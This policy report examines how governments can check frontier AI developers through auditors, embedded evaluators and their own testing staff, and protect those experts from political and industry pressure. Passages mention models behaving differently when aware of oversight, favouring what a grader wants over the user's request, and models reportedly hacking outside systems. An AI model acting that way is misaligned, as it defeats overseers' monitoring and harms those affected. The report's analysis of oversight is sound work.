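IFP reports that within days of the release, the White House hastily set up a multi-agency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Some agencies had access to Mythos and others did not. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending the country's power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks later. Testing capacity was also uneven, and IFP considered CAISI far too small for its job.

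European bodies also depended on what the developers were willing to offer. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. KFGO reported in May that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described "good exchanges" with Anthropic but would not speculate about whether they would lead to access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. Regnier said that once the August powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed to.

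In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

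Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the companies' announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect.

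In-house skill explains part of the difference. Britain's cybersecurity agency is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence service, which has employed mathematicians to make and break codes for decades. Few other public bodies could have judged such a discovery, and a parliamentary committee with the same papers would have had to ask someone else whether they were right.

But the American infrastructure agency is also a specialist body, and its staff know a great deal about cyber attacks. Its immediate problem with Mythos was that it did not have the model, which more hiring would not have solved. The British agency's mathematicians could not have confirmed a weakness that nobody had told them about. In both cases the developers were the first to decide who would learn what, and in December they chose to tell a government early.

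A claim to have found a cryptographic attack is also easier to check than a claim about what Mythos could do to a hospital's network. It takes some work to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. Many mathematical discoveries are also easier to check than to make. A cryptographer can follow a written argument line by line without using the model that produced it, and can sometimes test an attack by choosing a secret key and seeing whether the method recovers it faster than it should. What Mythos could do to the hospital depends on its tools, its instructions and how well the hospital defends itself. Testers have to run the model many times, and another team may reasonably disagree about what the results mean.

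The cryptography case is therefore weaker evidence for public expertise than it first appears. It shows that a skilled agency, once briefed by an ally, can quickly confirm a claim that is unusually easy to check. It is also unclear how much of the analysis the British agency repeated. If it relied heavily on American work, its agreement adds less than a separate check would. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, which is stronger evidence that the problem is real, though they may not have found the same ones.

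A better comparison would have the same agency check both kinds of claim with equally good access. The British mathematicians would probably take longer to judge a model's hacking ability than to judge a proof, and might need colleagues with different skills. The American infrastructure agency could probably have learned something useful about Mythos within a week of getting access.

The British agency could also confirm only the weaknesses that the developers chose to report. To learn whether the unreleased models had found others, it would need the companies' records, or access to the models and time to search with them.

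## Whether outside auditors, contractors and AI tools can replace public expertise

Few public bodies have the staff or access to search a developer's records themselves. One alternative is external auditors, organisations outside both the developer and government that check a developer's safety claims or practices. The leaders of six companies promised to use external auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

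### Who hires the auditors and who reads their reports

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's own board, which makes sure the company fixes any problems.

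Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed dates for this on 3 December. Each will hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

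Under this arrangement the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates what it will examine and normally pays for the work. None of the four layers includes a public official. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

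Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm could audit controls it had helped design. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules on who can audit.

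The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and have no other significant business with them. It also asks that payment never depend on the findings and that evaluators have full editorial control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a favourable but narrow audit might help a developer in court even if it didn't cover the relevant danger.

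### What the first evaluators may see

Two of the six companies have already given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic shows its evaluators material it considers too sensitive to publish, and they can report their conclusions.

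OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The research organisation Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

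Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Much of this would be useful to a government tester, but the access is narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

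These limits could matter a great deal. On the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Auditors could examine the model thoroughly and still miss such warnings, which they would be most likely to find in messages between colleagues or hear about from a worried employee.

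The rules on publication are a compromise. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they usually don't learn from a developer's own report.

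OpenAI had earlier published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a risk.

Outside evaluators have already given the public information that governments had not. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating AI research, then published its original review and an update reflecting planned changes to the report. According to NPR, METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work alarmed others in the field and prompted calls for new regulation.

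Only a few organisations can do this work, however, and they are closely connected to the companies and to one another. METR's site lists access and tokens (free use of models) from developers, a partnership with UK AISI and technical assistance to the EU AI Office (METR). If the Office asked METR to help check a METR audit, the check would not be independent. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that hopes for such an offer may judge the likely buyer leniently. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators also face political attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members often worry about AI risk.

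In August, METR, the best-known evaluator, announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times what its public counterpart, CAISSI, receives in a year. It also disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believed that no sensitive information was taken. Evaluators with deep access to several developers will be attractive targets for thieves, so a government that relies on them needs to be able to judge their security as well as their science.

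### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 members, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, the House transportation committee investigated and published its final report in September 2020.

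Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and in both crashes that reading was wrong. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this, even though some of its employees authorised to represent the FAA knew.

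Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training for pilots. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the changes. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

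The FAA had engineers who could have understood MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. But they didn't know how it had changed or how Boeing's own pilot had coped with it, and there were too few of them to investigate. Even when the FAA had the facts, it didn't always follow its experts' analysis. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

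Hadfield and Clark cite the 737 MAX as a warning about private verifiers, and the case closely resembles frontier AI in some ways. The people who checked the aircraft depended on Boeing for their access and pay, and the aircraft changed after officials had formed a view of it, as an AI model can after a test. The accord's auditors are better placed in that they will work for separate organisations, and some can publish what they find, which Boeing's employees could not. But the government behind them has less power, because no American agency has to approve a model before its release, whereas the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft.

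After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress continued to let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but changed the terms. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work, and requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems. An equivalent law for AI would let a public body reject a developer's choice of auditor and require the developer to report changes made after the audit.

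### Toyota's software and NASA's engineers

A regulator can also borrow experts from another public agency, as happened in the Toyota inquiry. Drivers had complained that Toyota cars accelerated on their own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, had traced some cases to floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and to pedals that stuck, but critics suspected the electronic throttle control system. NHTSA had very few specialists in electronics or software, so in March 2010 it asked NASA to investigate.

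NASA's engineers spent ten months looking for an electronic cause of dangerous high-speed acceleration in Toyota vehicles. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and examined the circuits, and test vehicles were bombarded with electromagnetic radiation to see whether interference could open the throttle. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing such acceleration, but cautioned that this did not mean such a fault could not occur.

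NASA had reported the limits of its search, but the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, dropped that caution when he presented the results. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," he said.

The question came up again in 2013, in an Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash involving a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert who had spent many months studying Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that it had defects that could cause a car to accelerate. He also said that NASA had been led to believe the car's main memory had error protection that it lacked. The jury found Toyota liable. Toyota disputed that its software was to blame, and settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The verdict didn't settle whether the software was at fault, but the testimony showed how even NASA could depend on a company's account of its own product.

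NHTSA could judge the mats, the pedals and the pattern of complaints, and it recognised that it needed help, which not every regulator does. But it could not assess NASA's methods, decide whether ten months was enough time or explain the limits of the findings to the secretary. A National Academies committee that reviewed the episode in 2012 found it troubling that NHTSA could not answer the public's questions convincingly on its own, and recommended a standing panel of technical advisers.

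NASA had no stake in Toyota's sales, so this arrangement avoided the conflict of interest at Boeing. It would be harder to repeat for frontier AI. The cars' software stayed the same while NASA read it, but an AI developer may replace a model two or three times in ten months. A model's abilities also come from training, so nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading the code line by line.

### Between public staff and company-paid auditors

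The United States can already buy expertise like NASA's through federally funded research and development centres, which a university or other contractor runs for a government agency under a long-term agreement. The best known is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA and which has landed several rovers on Mars. These centres can pay more than the civil service and do not depend on the companies they assess.

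The Federation of American Scientists has proposed strengthening the early-access rules in Executive Order 14409 and names four possible outside assessors, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. They would assess the models, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add time to the review, and the government may have a model for at most 30 days.

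The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* also proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new AI laboratory to evaluate models, develop standards and investigate security risks. The laboratory could attract researchers by giving them the freedom to publish. A prototype with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, as a guide to the full version.

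That comparison probably understates the laboratory's cost. The institute's budget works out at about $186,000 per member of staff, compared with the $456,000 per post that IFP's assumptions imply for CAISSI. A laboratory competing for frontier AI researchers would have to employ fewer people or spend far more.

Setting up such a centre would also take time. The most recent one sponsored by the Commerce Department, for cybersecurity, took 17 months to go from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. Federal rules also require the sponsor to have enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work, so a department with no experts of its own cannot lawfully sponsor one. Under the proposal, CAISSI's predecessor, CAISI, would oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it.

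EU law provides for a reserve of experts, called the Scientific Panel. Its 60 members must be independent of AI providers, and they first met shortly before the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The panel can send the EU AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, and the Commission can appoint panel members as outside experts to evaluate a model. Those members could then get access that an American auditor would have to negotiate, but they would be doing the work alongside other jobs.

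A public body can also hire a contractor to build a test that the body then uses itself. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve useful or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, had experts write the questions and others with doctoral-level knowledge review them. Scale keeps the questions private and has tested about 30 frontier models on them.

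The partnership was announced in February 2025 and produced this first benchmark in October 2026, 20 months later. Scale says it could now repeat the work in other fields. Scale has its own conflict of interest, because Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 and CAISSI might want to test Meta's models. A public body can reduce the risk by keeping its own copy of the questions, adding some the contractor has never seen and running the test on its own computers.

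| Option | Access to developers' information | Conflict of interest | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors that developers hire | Can be deep, but the developer sets the terms | Developer chooses the auditor and usually pays | OpenAI's pilots last six weeks to four months |
| Existing federally funded centres | Whatever the sponsoring agency can obtain | No developer funding; reliant on the agency | Contracts and secure sites exist, but assessment adds a step |
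| National AI Laboratory | As above | As above | About 12 to 18 months to set up |
| EU Scientific Panel | Through the Commission's legal powers | Members must be independent of AI providers | Available now, but part-time |
| Contractor benchmarks | Needs only the ability to question the model | Contractor may have ties to developers | 20 months for the first one |

Auditors hired by developers currently have the deepest access but also the clearest conflict of interest. Legal powers to obtain records would change that trade-off more than any new institution would, because a federally funded centre with a right to the same records would be the better choice for a disputed case. Until an American agency has such powers, its assessors will see only what developers agree to show them.

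### AI tools for overseers

AI models could take over some of the reading and testing that overseers lack the staff to do. The EU AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies in August, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A model could read every reply in an afternoon, compare it with the company's earlier documents and list statements that seem to conflict. It could also write variations on a test question and run them overnight.

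AI tools are much safer for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model flags a contradiction between pages 40 and 900 of a company's reply, an official can check both pages. If it flags none, the official has to trust it or read the whole reply.

AI tools can reduce the logs of AI agents' actions to a number that a specialist can read, but they will miss some misbehaviour. Suppose a developer hands over the logs of a million agent runs, of which 100 contain serious misbehaviour. A tool that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand would flag about 1,090 runs. At 20 minutes each, a specialist could read them in about nine or ten weeks, whereas nobody could read all million. But the tool would miss ten serious cases, and no human would review them. The overseer would know what share of cases the tool misses only if someone had tested it by planting known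 cases in the logs.

DualChem gives some evidence of how well current models judge danger, a more demanding task. Scale found that models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Their ratings of how serious a question was also differed significantly from experts' ratings, and they usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful purpose. Scale's research lead found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A regulator that asked one of these models to sort chemistry requests by danger would therefore get a different order from a chemist's. The benchmark didn't test models on reading documents or searching logs, where they may do much better.

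The best tools also come from the companies under scrutiny. A model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, especially if the same developer trained both. Its agreement then adds little, for the reason Goldman gives about experts who copy one another. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of oversight, and that as training progresses they can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for. If an official hints at the answer they expect, the model may give that answer.

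Overseers can also lose access to AI tools. Two leading American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, which could have interrupted any investigation that relied on them. A developer might also be able to see an overseer's queries, unless the model ran on government computers.

Public bodies can limit these problems by using one company's model to check another's, or by keeping an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, even if it is less capable. Evaluators are also building tools, including Transluce's Docent, which analyses what agents do. A public body's staff must test whichever tool it chooses on cases with known answers, and retest it whenever it changes. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This also applies to the AI tools that overseers use.

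### How much skill a public body has to keep

A body that commissions outside work has to decide what the auditor should examine, choose someone competent to do it and recognise what the report leaves out. It then has to explain the result to ministers or legislators without overstating it, which is where the Toyota inquiry went wrong. Interactional expertise is enough for much of this, but checking an audit's quality requires people who can run the tests themselves.

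A regulator could check outside audits with a small staff. Suppose that six developers each release four major models a year, and that an auditor reports on every one. If two specialists each spend three weeks reviewing each report, the 24 reports take 144 weeks of work. Repeating part of the testing for a quarter of the reports, at ten weeks of work per report, adds 60 weeks. Five people who each work 44 weeks a year could cover the total of 204 weeks.

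Five people could not cover all the subjects. A body would need ten specialists to have two each in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, model behaviour and safeguards. Having two in each subject would let one challenge the other's interpretation and leave the body with some expertise if either resigned. Two engineers to run the models and someone who understands contracts would bring the team to 13. On IFP's assumptions, the team would cost about $5.9 million a year, compared with $84 million for a fully equipped CAISI that did its own testing and much else. These figures are rough, and the team would need to be larger if auditors often disagreed with developers.

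Outside auditors can replace many public testers, but the government would still need a dozen or so of its own to check the auditors' work. These testers would have to be about as good as the auditors and would be the hardest to hire. CAISSI, which had 20 to 30 staff at the last count, could probably assemble such a group if it gave up some of its other work.

The group would also need evidence to review. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose evidence about risk and empowers government bodies to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says this approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The accord has no equivalent, so a company can meet its December deadline, receive its auditor's report and pass it to its own board without sending CAISSI a copy.

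## Whether government experts can work independently of politics and industry

Government specialists who check an auditor's report may reach a conclusion that the president or a developer dislikes. Their work is of little use if they can't report that conclusion and keep their jobs. Such independence has been hard to maintain at CAISSI, the American testing centre, which since April 2026 has lost two directors, faced limits on its public reports and moved closer to the White House.

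### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, then called CAISI, but he lasted only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The department did not give that reason. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction and had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

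Anthropic and the administration were in open dispute at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk. This dispute would explain the removal better than concern about conflicts of interest would. Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, and anyone worried about ties to developers had the same reason to object to Burns's time at OpenAI.

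The replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop*), but the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, had simply called Fall the centre's next director. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that there still wasn't one.

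### What the centre stopped publishing

In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the centre's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Trump's executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A pause had a plausible purpose, since the order created classified cyber tests and a careless public report might reveal details of them.

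Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Budd (2026) supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but argued that outside researchers learn from the centre's findings and that American businesses need its warnings about unsafe Chinese models.

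Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna asked why both directors had left, why the department had taken down the documents on testing agreements and why it had blocked reports. He also objected that the centre's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the centre was supposed to study both under Trump's AI Action Plan and publish the results "as appropriate".

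The same ABC News page went too far in reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists several publications since the June pause, including assessments of three Chinese models, a guide to handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

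The list has no assessment of an American model since June. The gap seems to predate the pause, because the last such assessment listed appears to be a joint test with UK AISI from when the centre was the US AI Safety Institute. Politics could explain why a government publishes the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones. The reason could also be innocent, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets the centre test them without permission, whereas American developers hand over unreleased models in confidence. Confidentiality would be a much weaker excuse if the centre also published nothing about American models already on sale.

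Britain's AISI provides a partial check on the results CAISI does publish. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found the model closer to the older Opus 4.5. Both governments would have to distort their results in the same way for such a comparison to mislead, though the institutes work together and may share methods and mistakes.

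### The argument for moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. This would explain why Budd addressed the June letter to them and only copied in Lutnick.

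In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The events of early summer support the argument about prominence and suggest that a technical body can be independent yet have little influence on decisions made elsewhere in government. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted access to it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Neither the test nor the briefing appears to have had much effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between people with access to the president, including the Treasury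 secretary, Scott Bessent, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and several business leaders.

Closeness also draws the experts into those struggles. Cairncross was clashing with Bessent in June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and an expert who reports to one side may find it hard to give an answer that helps the other. The argument about money is difficult to test because the administration had asked Congress to increase the centre's budget before the autumn move. Better evidence that closeness helps would be a case where the centre's findings changed a White House decision and the public later saw those findings.

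### UK AISI inside the Cabinet Office

UK AISI is also close to political power. It sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, has advised the prime minister on AI. Yet it publishes research and compares Chinese models with American ones by name. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the American centre found. This is good evidence that UK AISI does useful work, but weaker evidence that the American centre does not, because developers choose what to list and the American testers may have reported their findings privately.

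Britain's experience suggests that a technical body can work near a head of government without being silenced. How officials are hired and dismissed may explain part of the difference from the United States. British civil servants normally win their posts through open competition, and ministers do not usually dismiss them personally, so a minister would find it harder to remove a director over a past employer. But no law guarantees UK AISI's right to publish, so a future minister could restrict its reports much as American officials did in June.

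Both institutes are also exposed to pressure from developers, whose cooperation is voluntary. NIST (2026) describes the American testing agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements".

### How industry can influence testers without bribing them

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, which can happen without anyone breaking the law. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

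Access to models is probably the easiest form of pressure to overlook, because honest testers may respond to it for good reasons. Suppose that testers find a fault in a model. If they tell only the developer, there is an 80% chance that it will fix the fault. If they also publish, the chance rises to 95%, but there is a 10% chance that the developer will be angry and withhold its next ten models. The testers would have expected to find five similar faults in those models and get four of them fixed. On average, publishing therefore gains 0.15 of a fix and loses 0.4 of a fix (10% of four).

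Testers who care only about safety would keep quiet about faults every time publishing them risked losing access to the models. The public would then never learn how many faults the testers had found, and the calculation that favors silence leaves this out. A legal right to test the models would remove the risk and make publishing the better choice.

Officials' past and future jobs can also compromise their independence. Those who have worked for a developer may hold its shares or feel loyal to old colleagues, and those who hope to work for one may avoid making enemies there. This can happen even without a job offer, because the industry has only a handful of large employers and officials can easily guess which ones might hire them.

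Experts can also lose their independence by coming to share the outlook of the people they oversee, which is harder to detect than direct pressure from politicians or companies. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or meet socially. AI testers and developers' safety researchers often belong to the same small community. They may agree that a danger is remote because they have examined the evidence, or because everyone they know thinks so. If their community worries a great deal about AI, they may instead give too much weight to an alarming test.

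Industry can also bypass the experts by appealing directly to political leaders. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests", and Transformer's account of the summer includes business leaders among those who influenced the president. But developers sometimes support stronger government testers. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. It may have done so out of public spirit, or because it prefers a capable tester with no power to block a release to a regulator with that power.

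### Studies of the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Studies of other fields have found that it can make officials either more lenient or tougher.

For *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the hope of a private job had made them lenient. Perhaps this was because winning cases showed future employers how good they were. The study did find some signs of leniency among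 lawyers based in Washington.

By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Later patents also cited these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, examined analysts at credit rating agencies who left to work for companies they had rated. The study compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings, but the study found no evidence that they did the same for other companies.

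*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses a large collection of public CVs to trace moves between American banks and their regulators. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. This is hard to reconcile with regulators trading leniency for jobs, and fits better with the idea that strict rules make knowledge of regulation more valuable to banks.

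None of these studies assigned people to careers at random, so the officials who left may have differed from those who stayed in ways that also affected their decisions. The studies still suggest that the effect depends on what future employers reward. An SEC lawyer can impress a law firm by winning cases, whereas a patent examiner does not help a company by rejecting its application.

In AI testing, someone who breaks through a model's safeguards shows a skill that every developer wants to hire, and so has a career reason to look hard. An official who decides whether a safety argument is good enough is more like the patent examiner. A public body could therefore worry less about the careers of people who attack models than about those of people who approve them. It could also copy the design of the credit rating study by having a second institute test a sample of the same models and checking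 whether staff who later join a developer had given its models unusually good results.

### Hiring people who have worked for developers

A rule against hiring anyone from a developer would exclude many of the best candidates. It would have barred Burns, Leung and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former research director. It would also have barred Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Universities and nonprofits train good specialists, but fewer of those specialists have seen how a developer prepares a model for release or know which unfavourable results a company might leave out.

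A public body staffed mainly by former developers would struggle to persuade a sceptical legislator that it was impartial, even if its work was excellent. It also matters which company the staff came from, because a former Anthropic researcher who has kept Anthropic shares has a financial interest in a mild report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI.

A specialist with a conflict of interest can often handle it by recusal, which means staying out of the affected decisions, and still do most of their work. If six developers each release four models a year, a specialist who avoids one former employer can still work on 20 of the 24. Recusal is harder when a team has very few people in each subject. If both of its biologists came from the same developer, nobody on the team could judge the biological tests on that company's four models. Managers would need to spread recruits from each company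 across subjects or borrow a reviewer from elsewhere.

### Which safeguards would help

Government experts can face political pressure, such as a president removing a director, and industry influence, such as a tester wanting a job at OpenAI. Safeguards against one do little to prevent the other.

| Safeguard | Effect on political pressure | Effect on industry pressure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
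| Disclosure of interests | Little | Shows who has ties to which developer | Leaves the conflict in place |
| Recusal | Little | Keeps people away from a former or likely employer's models | Hard for very small teams |
| Cooling-off period | Little | Delays the reward for being lenient | Deters recruits |
| Fixed term | Makes early removal harder or more visible | Little | May be hard to enforce in the United States |
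| Statutory mandate | Makes the body harder to abolish or sideline | Can include a right to test models | May not protect the people who run it |
| Duty to publish | Exposes suppressed findings | Exposes lenient findings | Needs exceptions for dangerous details |

American federal ethics rules already generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. After leaving government, officials may not represent a new employer to the government on specific matters they handled. They can usually still take the job and advise the company privately, which may be what the company wants from someone who tested AI models for the government.

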